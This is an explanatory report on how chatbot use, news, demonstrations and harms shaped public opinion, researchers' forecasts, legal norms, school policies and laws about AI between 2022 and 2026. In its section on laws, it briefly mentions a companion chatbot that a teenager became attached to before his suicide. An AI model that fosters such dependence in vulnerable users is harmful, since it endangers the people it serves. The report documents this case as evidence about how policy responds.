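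Swiss opinion changed in the same direction as American opinion over much the same period. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and a separate sample of 1,488 in the summer of 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make seven kinds of decision, such as granting a loan, choosing whom to interview for a job or releasing a prisoner. Averaged over the seven, the share who answered "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1%. The share who wanted a human to decide without help from AI rose from 18.0% to 25.5%.

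By the second Swiss survey, 45% of people had tried ChatGPT and fewer than 4% had never heard of it. Most of the seven decisions have little to do with chatbots, so if ChatGPT caused the change, it did so by changing people's view of AI in general. University graduates' acceptance stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. The two surveys sampled different people, so the researchers could not tell whether those who had tried ChatGPT were the ones who changed their minds.

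### Comparing users with non-users

At any one time, people who use AI a lot think better of it. For *AI*, a 2025 survey report, Gallup asked people whether AI is just the latest in a long line of technologies that people will learn to use for their benefit, or is very different and threatens to harm them. Among daily users of generative AI, 71% chose the first view, compared with 35% of people who never used it. Age, gender and other personal characteristics made much less difference. Gallup suggested that acceptance might grow as use expanded.

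Worried people may avoid AI, so a difference in worry between users and non-users doesn't show that use changed anyone's mind. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, found signs of this avoidance in the 2023 and 2024 waves of a British government survey, with 9,172 respondents. People who worried about AI's effects on society were less likely to use it often, and the link was stronger among women. Stephany and Duszynski argue that this reluctance can be a reasonable response to real harms. But each wave questioned different people, so the data don't show whether the worry or the decision not to use AI came first.

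A Danish panel can separate the two because researchers asked the same 5,899 people in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2024 whether the benefits of AI in health care outweigh the risks. By the second survey, 20% of the panel had tried ChatGPT. In 2022, 62% of these people had seen net benefits, compared with 35% of those who had still not used it by 2024. Much of the difference between users and non-users therefore existed before ChatGPT did.

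Among panel members who had been unsure in 2022, 29% of those who then tried ChatGPT came to see net benefits, compared with 14% of those who did not. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighting the sample to resemble the wider population, the researchers estimated that users' odds of moving from "unsure" to "benefits", rather than staying unsure, were about three times those of non-users. People who had a definite opinion in 2022 were less likely to become unsure if they had tried ChatGPT, but use did not seem to make their views more or less favourable.

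In an analysis without the population weights, unsure people who tried ChatGPT were also more likely than others to decide that the risks were greater. Using it may therefore help people form an opinion, often but not always a favourable one. Meanwhile, the panel as a whole became more negative, with the share who saw net benefits falling from 40% to 35% and the share who saw net risks rising from 3.3% to 6.7%.

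The Danish results are hard to generalise. Nearly half the panel had diabetes, the average age was over 60, and only 13% of those who had tried ChatGPT used it often. Something else, such as a new job or an enthusiastic friend, could also have led people both to try ChatGPT and to think better of AI.

### Experiments on direct use

An experiment avoids that problem by assigning chatbot use at random. In the largest one, a British study reported in *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), 1,041 working-age adults did three office tasks online in July 2023. They improved an email about a dispute at work, judged which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

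Afterwards, the ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to say that AI had more benefits than drawbacks or would benefit people like them. It was 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on some uses. On average, its members were neither more nor less afraid of losing their own jobs to a machine or to someone better with technology.

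They nevertheless became more supportive of government help for workers, especially retraining. Support for guaranteed jobs and unemployment benefits also rose, but the evidence for those increases was borderline. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who found ChatGPT useful expected to do well themselves but realised that others might not. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, and differences between groups make it less convincing. For instance, only men became more supportive of retraining, and men's support for unemployment benefits rose while women's fell by about the same amount.

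Everyone in the British sample already had a ChatGPT account, because the researchers could not build the chatbot into their survey. Most were close to beginners, since only 30% used it at least once a week and 23% never did. But the experiment measured the effect of about half an hour's extra use on people who had been curious enough to sign up, so it cannot show how someone who has avoided chatbots on principle would react.

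*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller experiment from April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. They enjoyed the chatbot more and feared it less than those who had not talked to it, and they became more critical and realistic about what it could do. Their fear of AI in medicine also fell, but their fear of more abstract or speculative uses did not, and they were no more hopeful about what AI could do for society.

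The two experiments differ on how broadly using a chatbot reassures people. In Britain, the reassurance extended to what AI means for humanity as a whole, while Schmidt and colleagues found that it was mostly limited to the chatbot itself. Their experiment had 220 people and could easily have missed an effect of the size found in Britain, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The British participants had also just seen ChatGPT help them with realistic work, which may be more persuasive than a chat.

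The way people use a chatbot also seems to affect their attitudes to AI. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) gave people three 20-minute laboratory sessions with ChatGPT. Using it made them more accepting of AI in general, especially if the session guided them to explore what ChatGPT could do rather than to complete a task. Some came away with uncritical beliefs about what AI would be able to do in future, so being less worried about AI doesn't necessarily mean judging it better.

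#### An algorithm as boss

An American experiment compared experience of AI with information about it. In February 2023, researchers recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 1,502 of them completed all three waves of the survey. Each worker hoped for a better-paid task. The researchers assigned the tasks at random, but told some workers that an algorithm had made the decision and others that a member of staff had.

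Everyone then read eight comments and rated their tone. Depending on the group, the comments were mostly hopeful expert opinions about AI, mostly critical ones, or predictions about fashion. Four to seven days later, in a survey that appeared to come from someone else, the workers said whether they wanted algorithms to replace people in government decisions such as granting parole or allocating food stamps.

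Having an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to these opinions, even among workers it had supposedly rejected. Workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put less effort into the task, so they had noticed what kind of boss they had, but they didn't connect the experience with government policy.

For decisions about where to step up enforcement against illegal building, hopeful comments raised support for using AI by 12 percentage points and critical comments lowered it by 8. Opinions about using AI in parole decisions hardly changed. People shifted towards the comments they read even when these contradicted their earlier views, although critical comments had little effect on those who were already sceptical.

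This is good evidence that a few paragraphs about AI can matter more than a personal encounter with it, but the encounter was narrow. Being assigned a task by an algorithm is different from having a chatbot help with a difficult letter, and only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time.

#### Old models and short contact

The American experiment and those by Schmidt and Haslberger's teams all ran between February and July 2023, and none gave participants more than about an hour with an AI system. Chatbots could then write an impressive email, but people did not yet expect them to do a junior colleague's whole job. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), which summarises the British results, warns that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

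Newer experiments have given people longer contact with chatbots, but most were designed to answer other questions. Google DeepMind's five-day experiment, for example, compared different chatbots rather than comparing use with non-use. Half of American adults now use chatbots, so it is also hard to find people for whom half an hour of use would be new. Researchers could instead pay regular users to stop for a month, as economists did with Facebook users in 2018, and see whether their worries change.

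### Why concern rose as use spread

Use can reassure individuals while a country becomes more worried, because the effect of use is small. Suppose that using a chatbot makes someone 10 percentage points less likely to be mainly concerned, which is the top of the range in the British experiment. About 49% of American adults now use one. If nobody had done so in 2022, the spread of chatbots should have lowered the national figure by:

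0.49 × 10 ≈ 5 percentage points

Instead the figure rose by 14 points, so on these assumptions something else must have added about 19. The British questions differed from Pew's, and the true effect of use could be smaller or larger, but it would have to be several times larger to cancel a rise of that size.

#### News

The timing suggests that news and conversation caused much of the jump between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. In July 2023 only 18% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Suppose that these people had started out as worried as everyone else, at 38%, and that every one of them then became mainly concerned. The national figure would have risen by:

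0.18 × (100 − 38) ≈ 11 percentage points

That is still less than the actual rise, even assuming that ChatGPT alarmed everyone who tried it. A large part of the increase almost certainly came from people who had heard about ChatGPT but not used it. They could have heard many public warnings about AI. In May 2023, for example, hundreds of AI experts and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

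Baumann and colleagues found that AI's share of all news articles in Switzerland had tripled. That count doesn't measure the articles' tone, and in the American experiment the hopeful comments had a stronger effect than the critical ones. More coverage should therefore increase worry only if most of it is unfavourable or readers remember the frightening parts best. News coverage also explains the years after 2023 less well, because AI stayed in the headlines while the national figure levelled off.

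#### Non-users

Half of American adults never use a chatbot, so any reassurance that comes from direct use does not reach them. Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson (2026) report in *Why don’t people use chatbots?* that most of these non-users have no plans to start soon.

Non-users cannot account for all the worry among the young, though. In 2026, 34% of adults under 30 did not use a chatbot, but 55% were more concerned than excited. Even if every non-user was concerned, 21% of the age group must have been concerned users. That is about a third of young users, and the true share is probably higher, since some non-users were surely not concerned.

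#### More use and longer use

If the spread of chatbots directly raised or lowered people's concern about AI, that concern should have changed most in the age groups where use grew most. The table below combines Pew's figures on use and concern.

| Age group | Change in share using chatbots, 2024 to 2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +11 points | +16 points |
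| 30–49 | +20 points | +4 points |
| 50–64 | +17 points | −9 points |
| 65 and over | +11 points | No change |

Across age groups, there is no consistent pattern between growth in chatbot use and growth in concern. Use grew by 11 points among both the youngest and the oldest adults, but concern rose sharply in one group and not at all in the other. Four age groups are too few to rule out a link, Pew changed its question about use in 2026, and a shift of three or four points in one group may be chance. Still, the spread of chatbots alone does not determine how worried an age group becomes.

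The effect of longer use is harder to assess. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for three years may have found faults, or noticed changes in themselves, that a half-hour experiment could not reveal. Young adults' opinions hint at this. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of adults under 30 think chatbots hurt their creativity, nearly as many as the 25% who think chatbots help it. Among people aged 30 to 49, the figures are 14% and 27%. But young adults may have been more critical about creativity from the beginning, and only by following the same users for years could researchers distinguish the two explanations.

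Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports on a yearly survey of Generation Z, people born roughly between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. This generation's use of AI is levelling off while its optimism declines, which suggests that new users are not causing the latest change in mood. According to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the share who feel excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% in one year, and the share who feel angry rose from 22% to 31%. The Gallup researcher Zach Hrynowski thinks worse prospects for entry-level work may explain the anger, and points out that the oldest members of the generation are the angriest.

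#### Jobs and concern for others

The timing of young adults' growing concern about AI fits fear about jobs better than it fits experience with chatbots. McClain and Park report that the share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among all adults, it rose from 64% to 71%. The timing does not prove that one caused the other, and people already uneasy about AI may be more likely to expect job losses.

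Most of this fear seems to be about other people's jobs. In a Gallup poll from February 2026, which the news site LatestLY reported, only 18% of American workers thought it likely that technology would eliminate their own job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. Comparing this with Pew's 71% overstates the gap, because Pew asked about a much longer period and about the whole country, and an economy can lose many jobs without most workers losing theirs. But people are also less pessimistic about themselves than about society when the question and the period are the same. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, while 31% expected it to be bad for them personally.

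This separation helps explain how people can like a chatbot and still worry about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of all adults, or about 60% of chatbot users, think chatbots help their productivity, while 5% of all adults think chatbots hurt it. An accountant who saves an hour a day with ChatGPT may value it and, for the same reason, worry that the firm will hire fewer trainees. That kind of worry would fit the British participants' support for retraining.

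Users also distinguish between kinds of harm. Gallup (2025) counted how many of six kinds of AI-enabled product people had used in the past week. Those who had used five or six were more positive than others about AI's effect on medical treatment and diagnosis, but more negative about its effect on the spread of misinformation. A single question about being "concerned" or "excited" cannot measure this, because someone who becomes less worried about one harm and more worried about another may give the same answer as before.

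### Dread, unknown risks and rare events

People's fear of a hazard often has little to do with how many people it kills. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described research in which people rated dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new and how controllable each seemed. Two factors explained most of the differences in the ratings. The first, dread, is high when people see a hazard as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it harms. The second, unknown risk, is high when the harm is new, invisible, delayed or poorly understood by scientists.

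Nuclear power scored high on both factors. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest and X-rays 22nd. Experts ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. Both involve radiation, but patients choose to have X-rays, from a familiar doctor. Slovic found that dread, more than the other factor, was associated with wanting strict regulation.

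Using a chatbot should reduce unknown risk, at least for the chatbot itself, because the user sees what it does and where it fails. It should reduce dread much less, because a regular user has no more say than anyone else in which models companies build or whether employers replace their staff. Pew's respondents seem to feel this lack of control. In February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

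Schmidt and colleagues' results fit this account well, since a conversation reduced fear of the chatbot and of familiar uses but not of speculative ones. The British experiment fits less well. Half an hour of office work with ChatGPT made people less likely to believe that AI threatens humanity, even though such a threat is about as dreadful as a risk can be. Participants may have judged AI as a whole by the harmless tool in front of them. Neither experiment measured Slovic's two factors, so they remain a plausible but untested explanation.

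Psychologists have also found that people treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. In an experiment that Ralph Hertwig and colleagues published in 2004, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses slightly more on average, 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble. Others had to learn the odds by pressing buttons as often as they liked and watching the results, and 72% of them took it.

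The students who learned from experience underestimated the rare loss partly because many never saw it. A typical student drew about 15 results in total, or seven or eight from each option. The chance that seven draws from the gamble include no loss at all is:

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

Chatbot users are in the same position, but the events are much rarer. Someone who has ten conversations a day has 3,650 a year. If a severe failure occurs once in a million conversations, more than 99.6% of such users will go a year without seeing it, and their experience will suggest that chatbots are safe. Newspaper readers learn about the same failure from a description, usually of one terrible case. They know that it can happen, but the story seldom mentions the millions of conversations without it.

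Two people can therefore worry by different amounts because one learned from experience and the other from description, even if neither is mistaken about what they saw or read. In Hertwig's experiment, students could have reduced the error by drawing more results. No individual can have enough conversations to do the same for a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, so regular users have to learn about it from someone else.

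## How have use and demonstrations changed norms and policy?

A demonstration can show people what AI does before they come across it themselves. In March 2023 President Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, showed him ChatGPT in the Oval Office. Biden also saw fake pictures of himself and his dog and heard cloned voices. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, later said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". That October Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

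The White House was working on AI policy before the demonstrations, though they may have made the order more urgent. It published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's launch. Reed also said that at Camp David Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, which gave him more to worry about.

### What followed ChatGPT in 2023

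On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. No major laboratory paused. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, so that model was a more direct cause of the letter than ChatGPT. The institute had also been organising open letters about AI since 2015. ChatGPT probably contributed mainly by giving the letter an audience, since millions of people now had some idea what it was about.

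In May, Richard Blumenthal, chairman of a US Senate subcommittee, opened a hearing on AI by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal then asked what would have happened if the recording had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. The demonstration presented a specific harm that anyone in the room could grasp.

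Sam Altman, who testified that day, had shown ChatGPT to about 60 members of the House of Representatives at a dinner the evening before. A company's chief executive is likely to choose examples that work, so legislators who learn about AI this way may learn more about what it can do than about how it fails. Altman told the senators that he favoured regulation. Congress had still not passed a general law on AI when its term ended in January 2025, and President Trump revoked Biden's order the same month.

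ChatGPT had less influence on the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and a draft that national governments prepared before ChatGPT's launch already covered general-purpose AI. After the launch, the European Parliament added specific duties for developers of large models, and the final law kept a version of them. Without ChatGPT, the law might have covered chatbots in less detail.

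### Researchers' forecasts

AI researchers also changed their expectations in 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey in 2022, before ChatGPT.

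A 13-year shift in a single survey is large compared with the one-year shift between 2016 and 2022. But such forecasts had also moved a long way before ChatGPT. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers in which the date for a very similar milestone moved 14 years in the opposite direction, from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076.

The wording of the question also matters a great deal. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116 rather than 2047, although the two events are nearly the same. The date for occupations had also moved earlier, from 2164 in the previous survey. Wording is unlikely to explain that shift, because the two surveys asked very similar questions, but the gap between the answers for tasks and occupations suggests that 2047 is not a precise estimate.

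Researchers changed their minds much less about particular abilities. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. If researchers had learned from ChatGPT that specific abilities were closer than they had thought, these dates would probably have moved more. ChatGPT may instead have changed their general sense of how fast AI was advancing.

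ChatGPT was also one of several possible causes. By the time of the survey in autumn 2023, researchers had seen GPT-4, Google's Bard, Bing's chatbot, two versions of Claude, the pause letter and a statement on extinction risk. Grace and colleagues did not ask which of these had influenced respondents, so their results cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from the rest.

Even after the shift, the researchers were far too cautious about mathematics. They gave a 50% chance that within 27 years AI would be able to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in the field, but it took only three years.

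### A talk at Harvard and a change of forecast

People can also change their minds after hearing an argument, without seeing AI do anything new. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an evening event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI could kill everyone, the subject of a book he had co-written. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

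About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most gave the same answer both times, and those who had heard least about the subject were the most likely to change theirs.

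| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Nine of the 15 newcomers changed their answer, all of them upwards. If each of the nine had been equally likely to move either way, the probability of this result would have been:

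(½)⁹ = 1/512 ≈ 0.2%

The newcomers' shift is therefore unlikely to be random, but its cause is unclear because the study had no control group. After an hour of discussion about extinction, people may feel they should give a higher number, even in an anonymous survey. Some might have changed their answers just because they had thought about the question for longer. Kestin and Soares could have tested this by asking a comparable audience the same questions before and after a talk on something else.

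People were asked about their familiarity with the subject only after the talk, which might have affected how they rated their earlier knowledge. The audience was also unusual, with a typical estimate of around 50% before the event, while the AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey gave a median of 5% for a similar question. And Soares was testing the effect of his own talk. The study is decent evidence that one evening's talk can change the views of interested newcomers in the short term, but nobody followed up to see whether the change lasted.

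AI's results can persuade people who already know the arguments. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews leading AI researchers on his podcast, explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) why he brought his forecast forward. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

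Mathematics was a large part of the reason. Patel says that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because researchers can quickly check whether a new method makes training more efficient. He also cites METR, which found that Anthropic was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as the year before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

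Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. This is a fair answer for problems someone has already defined, but the dispute is over whether AI research consists mostly of such problems.

Ordinary use can lead to the opposite conclusion. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) quotes a reader who uses AI at work every day as saying "this is not what I am seeing at all". Both observations can be accurate. The Millennium Prize result came from about 10,000 agents working together, and people who use a chatbot for tasks like tidying up a spreadsheet don't see anything like that.

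Specialists who have seen the same results still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that a rapid acceleration will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The episode's subtitle, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake," concerns the same question as the 2023 letter, whether to pause.

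### How lawyers learned to check

Daily use changes norms more slowly than a striking demonstration changes opinions, and nobody has to plan it. People who repeatedly run into the same failure give it a name, which helps them warn each other. After enough warnings, they expect any competent person to know about it. Someone who still falls for it seems careless rather than unlucky, so employers and courts begin to punish such mistakes. If the punishments don't work, or vary too much from place to place, someone writes a rule.

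The legal profession has gone through all of these steps since 2023. In the first prominent case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a man sued the airline, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. According to the federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, the man's lawyers filed a document on 1 March 2023 citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers reported two weeks later that they could not find most of the decisions.

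Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, had about 30 years' experience. He could not find one of the decisions when he looked it up, but assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. He did not connect ChatGPT's standing warning about false answers with the answers it was giving him. The colleague who signed the document had checked only its style and grammar.

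Judge Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but existing rules already made lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. In June he ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to the judges whom ChatGPT had named as authors of the fake decisions. Their worst offence was standing by the cases after the court questioned them. Castel wrote that things would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake promptly.

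Less than three years later, a federal appeals court found 16 invented quotations and five other serious errors in one lawyer's brief (Elrod, 2026, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*). The lawyer first blamed publicly available versions of the cases and admitted using AI only when asked directly. The court fined her $2,500. Elrod wrote that if ignorance of the risk had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so".

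By then everyone involved knew the problem as "hallucination." Computer scientists had used the word before ChatGPT, and Elrod quoted a 2024 opinion in which another appeals judge explained it to readers. Sharing a name for the problem made it much easier to cover in training courses and news stories, and Elrod cited both the courses and the stories as reasons lawyers should know better.

#### From penalties to rules

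Elrod's court had earlier considered requiring anyone who filed a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked any text it produced. In many of the 13 public comments, people objected that lawyers already had a duty to be accurate. The court dropped the idea and posted a reminder on its website instead.

In Florida, local courts each wrote their own requirements, and several made people disclose whether they had used AI. The Supreme Court of Florida, in *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), replaced these requirements with one statewide rule from 15 June. Whoever signs a filing, lawyer or not, now vouches that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The court also barred local judges from demanding disclosure of AI use.

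The new sentence in Florida's rule doesn't mention AI, although AI was the reason for it. It applies equally to a court decision that a chatbot invented and one that a clerk copied wrongly. This seems sensible because so many lawyers now use AI that a judge would learn very little from a statement that one of them had.

New York's courts have written a rule specifically for AI. People who plan to use AI must understand its capabilities and limits and make sure that their filings contain no fictitious authorities (Black, 2026, *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*). A Connecticut committee has proposed penalties that could end a case (Sawicki, 2026, *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations*). Other guidance comes from individual rulings. *A Ceaseless Struggle*, from the American think tank AEI, describes one, *Farris*, that lists six steps for lawyers who use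 AI.

The heaviest penalties have grown. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 of the other side's fees and recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. Georgia's highest court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months, according to the database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept since April 2025. His database also includes judges and an arbitrator.

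#### Whether the norm works

Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 such decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. The count had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

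The total can only go up, so the quarterly figures are more informative. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The fourth quarter had 117 after 54 of its 92 days. At that pace it would end with:

117 × 92 / 54 ≈ 200

The counts for recent quarters will probably rise as Charlotin finds more decisions, so the true fall is likely smaller than it appears. Still, the trend contradicts Elrod, who wrote in February that the problem was getting worse.

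Lawyers were using AI more over the same period. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use rose while cases fell, the number of cases per use must have fallen even faster.

The decline does not prove that the new norm works. Charlotin attributes most of it to better models, which invent fewer cases. Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, has pointed out that lawyers kept filing fake citations despite court orders, ethics opinions and training. Mistakes are also becoming harder to catch. Elrod observed that they are now often false quotations from real cases, which a quick search for the case's name will not expose. Some of the decline could therefore be because fewer mistakes are being caught.

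The norm also has less influence on people who are not lawyers. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, often because they cannot get a lawyer. They have no training in legal research and no licence to lose. In the database's entries for spring 2026, judges typically gave them a warning.

### Schools change direction

New York City's schools, the largest district in the United States, limited access to ChatGPT within weeks of its launch. Education Week (2023) reported that officials worried about cheating and put the site on a list of restricted websites with Netflix and YouTube. Los Angeles also blocked it. Neither district had much evidence yet of what pupils were doing with ChatGPT, and pupils could still use it at home because the blocks only covered school networks.

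About four months later, New York reversed the decision. In *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, David Banks, then the schools chancellor, announced that the schools would embrace the technology. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked both its potential and the fact that pupils would work in a world full of it. In October the district set up an AI Policy Lab. By then, other districts had copied New York's original ban, according to *180 Degree Turn* (Klein, 2023).

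New York City restricted AI in its public schools again in September 2026. *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (Gould, 2026) reported a one-year "pause" on AI use by pupils up to eighth grade, when they are about 13. The pause covers some 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils. Older pupils can use AI in limited ways, such as learning how it works. Pupils with disabilities and English learners keep their assistive technology. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students the same month.

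New York's second policy is much more specific than its first, distinguishing between ages and purposes and restricting teachers as well as pupils. Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that teachers can still use approved tools to plan lessons and translate materials, but not to grade work, counsel pupils in crisis or write special education plans. The stated worries have also widened from cheating to include children's ability to think for themselves. The policy also limits screen time in general.

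It is less clear that three years of classroom experience produced these rules. Parents' groups had campaigned for a moratorium, and more than half of the City Council had signed a letter against expanding AI in schools. Michael Mulgrew, the head of the teachers' union, said that parents were upset because "all they hear are these horror stories about A.I." If he is right, much of the pressure for the rules came from second-hand accounts. The city's guidance in March had contained no restrictions by grade. The new policy came little more than a week before term, and Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which tools the policy covered.

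Courts can recognise a failure more easily than schools can. A judge can look up a citation and know within minutes that the case does not exist. A teacher cannot tell from one essay whether a child is learning less than they would have without a chatbot, and people who disagree about AI can each point to pupils who seem to confirm their view. Judges in many places have therefore settled on much the same expectation, while New York's schools have changed their approach twice.

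### Laws that followed harm to users

Some failures have led to legislation. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Garcia then campaigned for a California bill on companion chatbots, which are designed for friendship or romance. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025.

California's law, SB 243, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue. New York State had passed a shorter law with similar aims that spring.

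Earlier deaths, not the ones that families linked to ChatGPT, led legislators to take up companion chatbots. New York passed its law before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and California's bill was nearly through the legislature by then. The Raine case may have helped that bill pass in its final weeks.

Fake sexual images led to a federal law. In 2023 a boy at a Texas high school used an app to turn ordinary photographs of Elliston Berry, then 14, and other girls into nude pictures, and shared them on Snapchat. Berry's family struggled for months to get the pictures removed and took the matter to Senator Ted Cruz. The resulting Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-made. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

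The girls had not used the app, so this law was a response to harm to bystanders. It also came before Grok's images spread on X, although platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal procedures. In Britain, Parliament made it an offence in 2025 to create or request such images, but ministers had not brought the offence into force. The outcry over Grok sped this up, and in January 2026 ministers announced that they would do so.

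### Does public concern produce law?

Polls showed a jump in general worry about AI in 2023, but the laws on companion chatbots and fake images came in 2025. Their timing fits the lawsuits and the campaigns of particular families much better than it fits the polls, which suggests that general worry was not enough to produce laws.

A closer comparison comes from California, where Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the same day that he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The same voters were worried about the same problem, so public concern cannot explain why one bill became law and the other did not.

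Lobbying may explain why California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 but signed SB 243. Technology trade groups had campaigned against AB 1064, while legislators had narrowed SB 243 so much that some child-safety groups withdrew their support. Newsom said he vetoed AB 1064 because it was broad enough to amount to a ban on companion chatbots for minors. Both explanations could be true, since a broad bill gives companies more reason to oppose it. A year earlier, Newsom had also vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Companies and investors had fought that bill too, and its supporters could not cite anyone who had already suffered such harm.

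Companies support some laws. Meta, Google and X supported the Take It Down Act, which the House passed by 409 votes to 2. The act requires platforms to remove pictures that victims report, a small burden for a large platform compared with redesigning its main product. Opposition came mainly from digital rights groups, which warned that people could misuse the removal procedure to suppress lawful material.

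Lawsuits affect companies even where no new law passes. In November 2025, five weeks before SB 243 took effect, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a stricter limit than that law required. But litigation is hard to treat as a cause separate from chatbot use, because the suits began with harm to users. The suits also gave legislators a parent who could testify.

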